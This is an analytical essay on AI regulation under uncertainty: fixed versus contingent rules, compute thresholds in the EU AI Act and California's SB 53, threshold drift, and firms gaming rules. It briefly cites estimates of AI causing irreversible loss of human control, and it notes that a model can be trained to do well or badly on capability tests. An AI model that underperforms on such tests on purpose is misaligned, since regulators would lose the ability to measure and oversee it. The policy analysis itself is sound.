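# Fixed or state-contingent rules for AI when the size of the risk is unknown

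## The choice between fixed, contingent and discretionary rules

Governments and companies have begun to limit how developers train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, when they may release them, and what they must check before release. The possible harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The limits have to be in place before the danger arrives, when nobody knows how large it is. A limit may therefore be so strict that it keeps a useful and nearly harmless product off the market, or so loose that it fails to prevent a disaster.

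A regulator can set a fixed rule now, set a rule now that depends on later findings, or wait and decide when the time comes. A town speed limit of 50 km/h, for example, is a *fixed commitment*, because its requirements and dates are set in advance and do not depend on later observations. A motorway limit of 130 km/h in dry weather and 110 km/h in rain is a *state-contingent commitment*. The authorities also set it in advance, but they specify a different requirement for each condition they may later observe. The condition that switches a requirement on or off, here the rain, is the *trigger*. A police officer who stops a driver for going too fast for the weather, where no sign gives a numerical limit, exercises *discretion*, the power to decide case by case without a prior commitment.

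A fixed commitment can change over time if the changes are known in advance, as with a law that tightens every January. Fixed and contingent rules can also be hard to tell apart. A compute threshold, which applies a legal duty to any model trained with more than a certain number of computing operations, treats models differently depending on their size, but the threshold stays the same whatever people learn about the danger.

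Governments already use discretion. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that the AI company Anthropic had already released. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) had closed just before the order. The median AI expert in the survey gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

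### What "size of the risk" means, and why nobody knows it

The size of a risk can mean its probability, its severity (how many deaths, how much damage), or the product of the two, which is the expected harm. For a rule that runs month by month, a more convenient measure is the *hazard*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how hazards add up over time. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.01 give a cumulative hazard H of 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe during those months is 1 − e^(−H), or roughly 11 percent. By the same formula, a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of ln 4, about 1.386.

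Gan takes that 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is the chance that humans irreversibly lose control while AI advances, without restraint, from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects such an advance to take 18 months. Spread evenly over that period, the risk is a hazard of 7.7 percent a month.

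Other informed people give very different numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the higher figure is a hazard of about 0.012 percent a month, about 650 times lower than the one above. The two hazards concern different events over different periods, so the ratio does not measure disagreement about a single risk. But a regulator choosing a monthly limit would have both estimates to consider. For a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a probability of 62 percent by 2050.

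Estimates of extinction risk vary just as widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers put the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which implies that a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the audience of an event at Harvard University, whose mean answer to a slightly reworded question was 50.5 percent before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from prominent individuals that range from 10–20 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that many of these people give no time frame, that they mean different things by "doom", and that small changes in assumptions change the answers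 a great deal.

The risk is hard to estimate partly because the catastrophe has never happened, so there is no frequency to count, and partly because the risk depends on what people do about it. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before any harm could reach the 10 percent mark. Their probabilities already include a guess about regulation, which makes them an awkward basis for deciding how much to regulate. Track records don't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) did equally well.

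*AI Snake Oil* argues that regulators should not act on such numbers, because the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) replies that this principle would rule out much existing law, and that the risk can be roughly estimated. One can separately estimate how likely very capable AI is, how likely it is to have goals that conflict with human ones, and how often a dominant species has driven out a weaker one, and then multiply the three. The reply seems right, and it shows that the risk is not negligible. But the estimate cannot be very precise, because if each of the three numbers may be off by a factor of two, the product may be off by a factor of eight.

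### A worked example

How much this ignorance matters depends on the rule. Suppose a new model brings a benefit of 25 units. The regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its expected harm is small (10) and a 20 percent chance that it is large (100). Allowing the model is worth 25 − 10 = 15 if the harm is small and 25 − 100 = −75 if it is large.

| Rule | Harm small (80%) | Harm large (20%) | Expected value |
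|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 15 | −75 | −3 |
| Always forbid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow only if harm is small | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The ban is slightly better than permission, the other fixed rule, but a small change in p, the probability of large harm, could reverse that ranking. Permission is worth 15 − 90p, which is positive whenever p is below one in six. A regulator who thinks p is 10 percent will allow the model and expect a gain of 6, while a colleague who thinks it is 20 percent will forbid it. Both would do better with the contingent rule, which is worth 15(1 − p) and beats both fixed rules at every p between 0 and 1. They don't need to agree on p to adopt it, provided that someone can tell before the model goes on sale whether it would cause large harm.

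Telling them apart takes a test, and tests err. Let m be the rate at which the test misses large harm, and f the rate at which it raises a false alarm over small harm. False alarms shrink the 12 that the rule earns in the good case to 12(1 − f). Misses let the large harm through in a share m of the bad cases, at a cost of 0.2 × 75 × m = 15m. The rule is therefore worth

12(1 − f) − 15m.

With no false alarms, the contingent rule beats a ban as long as m is below 0.8, a surprisingly lenient standard. False alarms lower that limit, to 0.64 at f = 0.2. A test that is no better than a coin toss (m = f = 0.5) gives −1.5, so a contingent rule with a useless trigger is worse than a ban. If companies can always pass, because they have learned what the test measures or because they run it themselves, then m = 1 and f = 0, and the value is −3, the same as under blanket permission.

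When a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, Tokson recommends a different criterion, *maximin*, which selects the policy with the best worst case. In the example, the worst case is −75 under permission and 0 under a ban. The contingent rule matches the ban's worst case only if the test never misses. With m at 1 percent, the rule's expected value is 11.85 but its worst case is −75, so a strict follower of maximin would choose the ban. Tokson does not go that far and supports fairly modest safety requirements for developers. A regulator can apply maximin without naming a probability, but the criterion gives no weight to a test that is very good yet imperfect.

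### Promises that become costly to keep

The regulator has a reason to make a promise if other people act before it decides, based on what they expect it to do. Otherwise, an official with full discretion and the same test would also allow the model when the harm is small and forbid it when the harm is large, with the same result of 12.

Now suppose everything is the same except that the regulator lets the model onto the market and can find out only afterwards whether the harm will be large, though still in time to prevent it. By then customers have rebuilt their work around the model, so stopping it would cost 80, while letting the large harm happen costs 75. A regulator who compares the two will leave the model on sale whether the harm is large or not. Since everyone can foresee this, no customer or company pays for a fallback, and the expected value is −3 again. A regulator who stopped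 the model anyway at that stage would do worse, with an expected value of 12 − 0.2 × 80 = −4.

Now suppose that companies believe the promise to stop, so they keep an older system running or a second supplier under contract. Stopping then causes no loss, ignoring the modest price of the fallback. The regulator does stop when the harm is large, and the value is 12. The difference of 15 comes entirely from what companies believed beforehand.

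A promise is *time-inconsistent* when it is best to make today but its maker will prefer to break it later, so others do not believe it. The idea goes back to *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), whose simplest example is a flood plain where a government would rather have no houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know it will protect the plain once enough houses stand there, so they build houses, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it, but a government that always did so would see fewer inventions.

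In the paper's two-period model, people make a decision x₁ before the government chooses its later policy π₂. A *consistent* policy picks the best π₂ with x₁ already in the past. The best plan made at the outset has to include one more term,

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)],

where S is the social objective and X₁ and X₂ describe how people's earlier and later decisions respond. The first factor is the effect of the expected later policy on the earlier decision. The bracket is what that decision is worth to society, directly and through later decisions. In the AI example x₁ is the choice to keep a fallback. An official who decides afresh each month leaves the term out every time, and Kydland and Prescott are careful to add that this has nothing to do with stupidity or bad intentions.

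The severity of the problem depends partly on how many companies there are. When there are many small companies, the expectation of a stop and the expectation of no stop are each self-fulfilling. If all the companies expect a stop, for example, they all keep fallbacks, so stopping does less damage than continuing. A single dominant company can deliberately go without a fallback, knowing that a stop would then do more damage than the harm it was meant to prevent.

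Kydland and Prescott want rules to be "simple and easily understood", so that a breach is obvious. They also suggest that legislators let new rules take effect only after two years, which slows deviation. They would allow exceptions in emergencies, but this leaves a large gap in the AI case, because a sudden finding of large harm is an emergency, and suddenly losing the model is an emergency for its customers. *Time Consistency*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, applies the same reasoning to bank regulation and taxes. Guillouet and Martimort's *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (2019) treats the precautionary principle as an attempt at the same remedy.

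The rule need not be fixed. Kydland and Prescott note that a rule can account for uncertainty by making each decision depend on what people later observe. For practical policy, however, they preferred constant growth of the money supply and constant tax rates as long as economists understood the business cycle poorly. In their simulations, a government that kept re-optimising an investment tax credit could end up with worse results than one that left the credit alone. Someone who thinks AI risk is at least as poorly understood as the business cycle might likewise distrust elaborate triggers. But the parallel is loose, because a constant rule for AI lacks the long record of a constant tax rate and may be set at a disastrous level.

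### What absorbs the uncertainty

Uncertainty remains even when everyone believes a promise. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a planner who wants, say, cleaner air but does not know what it will cost. The planner can set a price on pollution, and firms will then clean up until another unit costs more than the price. Or the planner can order a certain amount of cleaning. With full knowledge, the two methods give the same result. Without it, as Weitzman (2018) restates in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, a fixed price holds marginal cost steady and lets the quantity vary, and a fixed quantity does the reverse.

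Which is better depends on where a mistake hurts more. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. Take σ² = 4 and C″ = 1. If marginal benefit falls steeply, with B″ = −3, then Δ = −6 + 2 = −4, and the planner should fix the quantity. If it is nearly flat, with B″ = −0.5, then Δ = −1 + 2 = 1, and setting a price is better. One of Weitzman's examples of the steep case is a river near the pollution level at which it just becomes unfit for swimming. There the planner should fix the amount of pollution and let the cost vary.

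A rule that fixes one outcome leaves another uncertain, whether or not the rule involves prices. In the worked example, permission secures the benefit of 25, but the harm could be 10 or 100. A ban holds harm at zero, but users may lose a good model. The contingent rule limits harm to 10, but the company then bears the uncertainty, because it builds a model that it has a one-in-five chance of never selling. Gan applies the same logic to the pace of AI development. A legal maximum on the hazard fixes the danger but lets development run late by an unknown amount, while a fixed division of a company's computing power fixes the dates but lets the danger vary. If harm climbs steeply past some point, Weitzman's formula favours holding the danger steady, provided that someone can measure it.

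Weitzman considered both simple instruments inferior to an ideal "contingency message", a state-contingent commitment that specifies what the producer should do in every state of the world. Weitzman set this ideal aside as infeasible because such a commitment is expensive to draw up and hard to understand, its variables are difficult to quantify, and it may be out of date by the time it is complete. Worst of all, often only the producer knows the true state, and the producer has reasons to misreport it.

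### Seeing and proving

A regulator that overcomes that last obstacle may still face another, because a fact can be observable without being verifiable. A fact is *observable* if the parties can see it, and *verifiable* if an outside auditor, inspector or court can establish it. The economist Oliver Hart built much of a Nobel-winning theory of contracts on this distinction. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses the recurring example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Both firms may know exactly what the coal costs to dig, but they cannot simply write a contract that ties the price to that cost if no judge could check it.

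In the worked example, suppose the regulator always learns in the end whether a model's harm is large but can prove it to a court in only one case out of ten. For the purposes of the rule, m is then 0.9, the value is 12 − 13.5 = −1.5, and a ban would have been better. The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the company must show that the harm is small, the cases without proof become false alarms instead of misses. With proof again available in one case out of ten, the rule is worth 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. That is small, but a rule of this form can never be worse than a ban as long as nobody can fake the proof.

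One objection is that parties can, in theory, write contracts on facts that no court can check, as the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed. In their scheme, the mine announces its cost and the plant may challenge the figure. If challenged, the mine pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to sell at a price between the announced cost and the plant's lower figure. If the mine accepts, it has shown that it lied about its cost, and the plant collects the fine. If it refuses, the plant pays a fine of its own. Fully rational parties would tell the truth from the start. Hart accepts the logic but reports knowing of no one who has used such a scheme in the eighteen years since its publication, and attributes this to people being less than fully rational. A regulator would be unwise to rely on a scheme with no known record of use.

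In practice, people choose a trigger that they can prove. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, in which control of a young company often passes from the founder to the investor once earnings or net worth fall below an agreed figure. These measures are not quite what the investor cares about, but an accountant can certify them. Weitzman mentions a similar substitution for open-pit mines. Because nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, the substitute is the anti-pollution equipment the mine has installed, which anyone can check. Hart's answer for whatever the parties cannot write down is to settle who decides, which in regulation means giving someone discretion over what the rules don't cover.

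AI rules differ a good deal in what an inspector must establish. According to Gan, a complete pause requires evidence that no computing power is being used to train or improve models, while a monthly ceiling on danger requires third-party assessors to judge the hazard itself.

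## Compute thresholds written into law

To enforce a compute threshold, an inspector has to establish only how many arithmetic operations went into training a model. Lawmakers use this number as a proxy for risk because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, and more capable models can presumably do more harm. Both relationships are inexact, and the one between training compute and capability changes from year to year.

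### The European line

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Uuk, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, 2026). Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tests and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros.

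A provider can rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require those arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the duties apply. Below the threshold, the Commission must act first by designating the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The burden of proof therefore falls on the provider above the threshold and on the Commission below it. When neither can prove how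 risky a model is, the law will tend to impose duties on some safe models above the threshold and miss some risky ones below it.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole. It is supposed to do so when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make a change necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text in force on July 27, 2026, although other parts of the Act had changed by then. The Commission had little practical experience to go on, since its powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, only began on August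 2, 2026.

### The American lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, their protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because it was meant to address the risk of biological weapons rather than general ability. Both thresholds were provisional. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments, was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and the order set no standard of evidence or waiting period for doing so. The 10^26 threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

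The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, puts the same number into statute. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

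The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider federal and international thresholds and outside views, and favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that others can verify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the department can only recommend changes and only the Legislature can adopt them. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 1, 2026. In August the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no finished report.

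California has twice considered a compute threshold that officials could change more quickly. In 2024, amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* would have let a state body update the definition from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power. Legislators removed it, along with other provisions, to address opponents' objections, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025). In November 2026, a panel appointed by Newsom recommended new AI legislation, including mandatory outside auditors and an emergency power to shut systems down. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* do not include a new compute threshold.

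All three thresholds are fixed commitments with some discretion. Each names an official or body that may reconsider the number, but none includes a formula for adjusting it to new facts. The executive order allowed the fastest updates but was also the easiest to abolish, since a later president could revoke it. A statute is harder to update or repeal. Kydland and Prescott had this tradeoff in mind when they suggested letting new rules take effect only after two years, a delay that does little harm when a technology changes slowly.

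### How the line drifts

AI is not such a technology. *Algorithmic progress* is any improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that it makes training about six times more efficient every year. If a certain capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

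C(t) = C₀ / 6^t.

Suppose a capability requires exactly 10^26 operations today, so that any model with more of it is above the American threshold. If the compute required falls by a factor of six each year, a developer can reach the same capability with 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement drops below the European threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. This would take 25 months at a factor of three a year and 12 months at a factor of ten, so at any of these rates both fixed thresholds would stop covering the capability within about two years.

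The same arithmetic shows how slow the review procedures are. The threshold can drift by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 during the three to six months allowed for objections in Brussels, not counting the Commission's drafting time. In California, suppose the department recommends a lower number in January 2027, the Legislature passes it that autumn, and it applies from January 2028. By then, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations could be as capable as one that would have needed about 57 times as many when Newsom signed SB 53 more than two years earlier. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay alone would allow the threshold to drift by a factor of 36.

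Progress may also have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. METR, an evaluation organisation, studied one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are now advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If the pace of efficiency gains had doubled too, they would go from sixfold to thirty-sixfold a year, and the 15 months would shrink to less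 than eight.

This became much harder to dismiss as mostly theory on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed training figures of a kind that leading companies had kept secret. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed that the best models were far above 10^26, and their estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the true figure as "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases and adds that the count includes reinforcement learning. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably still exceed the threshold.

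Under California's SB 53, a company with even one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, but the requirements for release reports and incident reporting apply only to models above that line. Anthropic can therefore release a leading model below the line without either requirement applying to it. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said the 10^26 line can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

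In another respect the line becomes stricter over time. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expects cheaper computing and continued investment to carry more models over 10^26 operations, so that the law covers developers its drafters never had in mind. A company that trains with 2 × 10^25 operations this year and quadruples the computation per run annually will cross the line in 14 months. The two trends do not cancel out, because a company that buys more chips may cross the line with a mediocre model, while a company with better methods may stay below it with an excellent one. The false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m from the earlier worked example can therefore both rise even though the rule has not changed.

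### What a fixed number is good for

Still, a compute threshold has advantages that are hard to get in any other way. Developers know it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the EU Act's recitals, providers can tell before a model is finished whether it will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. A company can then budget for its duties, and a regulator knows whom to watch before the model exists. Counting compute also takes little extra work, since developers have to track it anyway. Auditors can check the count against chips and records, and it does not depend on how the model behaves during a test.

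However, the compute total is still open to some dispute. SB 53 adds the operations of any later fine-tuning to those of the original run, but often one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Lawfare, a legal publication, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If the original training counts towards Airbnb's total, adapting Qwen for customer service might make the company a frontier developer. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer products near the frontier and stay outside the law by fine-tuning other companies' models. Lawfare favours counting the cumulative total but limiting which companies can be frontier developers. Lawyers can argue about such cases for a long time, but one amendment to the definition could settle them, which isn't true of disputes about how dangerous a model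 is.

Whether the drift is tolerable depends on what the threshold triggers. SB 53 mostly requires companies to provide information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes it as a response to the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late, because it first makes companies produce evidence. Under such a law, a false alarm creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a miss leaves the state without information it wanted about a model. This is a reason to set the threshold low, and it favours McCandlish's 10^25 operations over the present 10^26. If the threshold instead triggered a ban or a compulsory delay of several months, a false alarm would keep a useful product off the market. A count of operations is too poor a guide to danger to justify that by itself.

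### Lines that move, and tests of capability

A legislature could schedule reductions in the law, for example by dividing the threshold by six every January. This would still be a fixed commitment, and only as good as the estimate behind it. After two years the threshold would be 36 times lower. Assuming the aim is to hold capability constant, that would be four times too low if the true gain in efficiency had been threefold a year, because the threshold should have fallen by a factor of only 9. If the gain had been tenfold a year, the threshold would be almost three times too high. An unchanged threshold would be 9 times too high in the first case and 100 times too high in the second.

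Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento seem to want a relative threshold instead, one that follows the best current models. The EU's threshold is meant to reflect the state of the art, and California's review is meant to keep its definition focused on models "at the frontier". A relative threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it becomes a worse measure of danger even faster than a fixed one does. For example, suppose a rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the operations used in the largest existing run, which today is 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will rise from 10^25 operations to 4 × 10^25 within a year.

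| Years from now | Operations needed for today's top capability | Fixed line | Relative line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

The relative line rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls, so models with today's top capability can fall below the line after about nine months instead of 15. If that capability includes, say, expert help with a pathogen, it is just as dangerous when many models have it. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. A relative line also loses much of the advantage of using compute, because developers cannot know before training whether they will be covered unless they know the size of their competitors' runs, which competitors usually keep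 secret.

The obvious remedy is to measure capability directly, but one recent proposal goes only part of the way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies set common limits in terms of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike a count of operations, the loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. But Kaplan's comparison shows how much it leaves out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would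 have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning in the second stage, which can greatly raise capability without changing the pretraining loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern in OpenAI's data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart. SB 53's threshold is better in this one respect, because it counts the operations of both stages.

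Setting the limit by a finished model's test score avoids the problem but creates others. The developer learns the score only after it has paid for the training. Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal limit were 155, a court could not tell whether the model exceeded it. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to do well or badly on them.

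The EU's combination of compute and capability tests is the most workable of the existing designs, though it doesn't seem elegant to me. Providers must come forward if their models pass a compute threshold, and regulators decide disputed cases by looking at what the models can do.

The EU AI Act's rule is weakest for models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, because the Commission has to notice the dangerous ones without notification from their providers. As methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below that threshold unless the Commission lowers it.

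### Firms that learn where the line is

The drift described so far requires no bad faith, but a precise threshold may also change how companies behave, because they can see exactly how far they may go. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulates 80 firms over 240 periods. Each firm has a level of risk r, and the law permits any level up to a threshold θ, initially 0.58. In every period, each firm picks one of seven strategies, from generous over-compliance to open violation. Strategies closer to the threshold are cheaper and do more latent harm. The firms learn by trial and error which strategies pay, and they copy profitable competitors.

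The main outcome is the share of firms just inside the line, meaning those with 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ 0.045. A firm with a risk of 0.55 counts as crowding the boundary, but one with a risk of 0.50 does not. The simulation calculates this share once from the firms' actual conduct and once from the noisy score the regulator sees, because a more precise score could otherwise look like a change in behaviour.

Five kinds of regulation, each with 30 random starting points, gave these averages over the last 30 percent of the periods:

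| Regulation | Crowding in conduct | Crowding in the score | Consumer harm | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, never updated | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise, never updated | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise, updated after harm or crowding | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

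A more precise score drew firms towards the threshold and raised harm. Most of the apparent crowding came from the clearer measurement, but firms' conduct also shifted, by 4.4 percentage points. Ordinary updates to the threshold reduced harm slightly but barely changed the crowding, because many firms moved to the new threshold.

The learning regulator used the same trial-and-error method as the firms and could tighten or relax the threshold, raise or lower the number of audits, or do nothing. It reduced both crowding and harm, but its rule churn, a measure of how much the rules moved, was almost 13 times that of the ordinary updates. According to the paper, this regulator may have had too little training. For AI, the churn would be a serious problem, because a company that plans a training run months ahead gains little from a precise threshold if it cannot guess where the threshold will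 be when the run ends.

The anti-gaming design resulted in less harm with far less movement. It made audits less predictable without increasing their expected number, and added a guardrail that triggered a review when signs of harm appeared, even if the firm was within the limit. The guardrail accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, whereas removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. The guardrail's nearest equivalent in the laws above is the Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25.

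These numbers describe simulated firms, and the author chose the costs and harms of each strategy to make the mechanism visible. In the precise, never-updated regime, 27 percent of firms were in open breach of the threshold while the regulator detected about 4 percent, which is very different from the situation of a few closely watched AI companies. The size of the effect also depends on the width of the band. Widening it from 0.045 to 0.080 reduces the difference in conduct between precise and vague rules from 4.5 points to 1.2. The simulation makes crowding plausible for compute thresholds but does not show that it happens.

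Kaplan's disclosure is the best available hint about real behaviour, and it suggests that Anthropic was not gaming the threshold. A company trying to avoid SB 53 would probably stop just short of 10^26 operations and would have little reason to ask for a lower threshold. Anthropic recommends a threshold ten times lower, and its models often used considerably less compute than the law's threshold. Better algorithms are a simpler explanation for that lower compute use than an attempt to avoid the law.

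## Start dates that depend on events: the EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its duties on *high-risk* AI systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, not its size. Examples are software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Providers of such systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. For systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the start date was a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making both dates depend on an event.

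### The Commission's trigger

The event was the availability of help for companies, including technical standards. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into such standards. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply, although it may comply in other ways. The work was already late in April 2025, when a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that companies could manage without the standards because they "are not mandatory". By November the Commission had changed its position. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act, listed missing standards, missing guidance and delays in appointing national authorities among its reasons for postponing the rules.

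Under the proposal, the Commission would issue a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for systems in products. If the decision came late or never, they would start anyway on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. With T as the date of the decision, the start for stand-alone systems was therefore the earlier of two dates:

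S = min(T + 6 months, December 2, 2027).

| Commission decision | Stand-alone systems | Systems in products |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| March 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 |
| September 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Never | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

For stand-alone systems, only about ten of the sixteen months between the old start date and the latest new one depended on the trigger. The amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, and even a decision that day would have put the start in late January 2027.

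Unlike the regulator in the earlier worked example, the Commission would have considered only whether companies had the tools to comply, not how dangerous the systems were. Even if high-risk systems had turned out to be much more harmful than expected in early 2027, the proposal would not have brought the rules forward. It limited companies' compliance costs but left the public with the uncertainty about how long it would go without protection.

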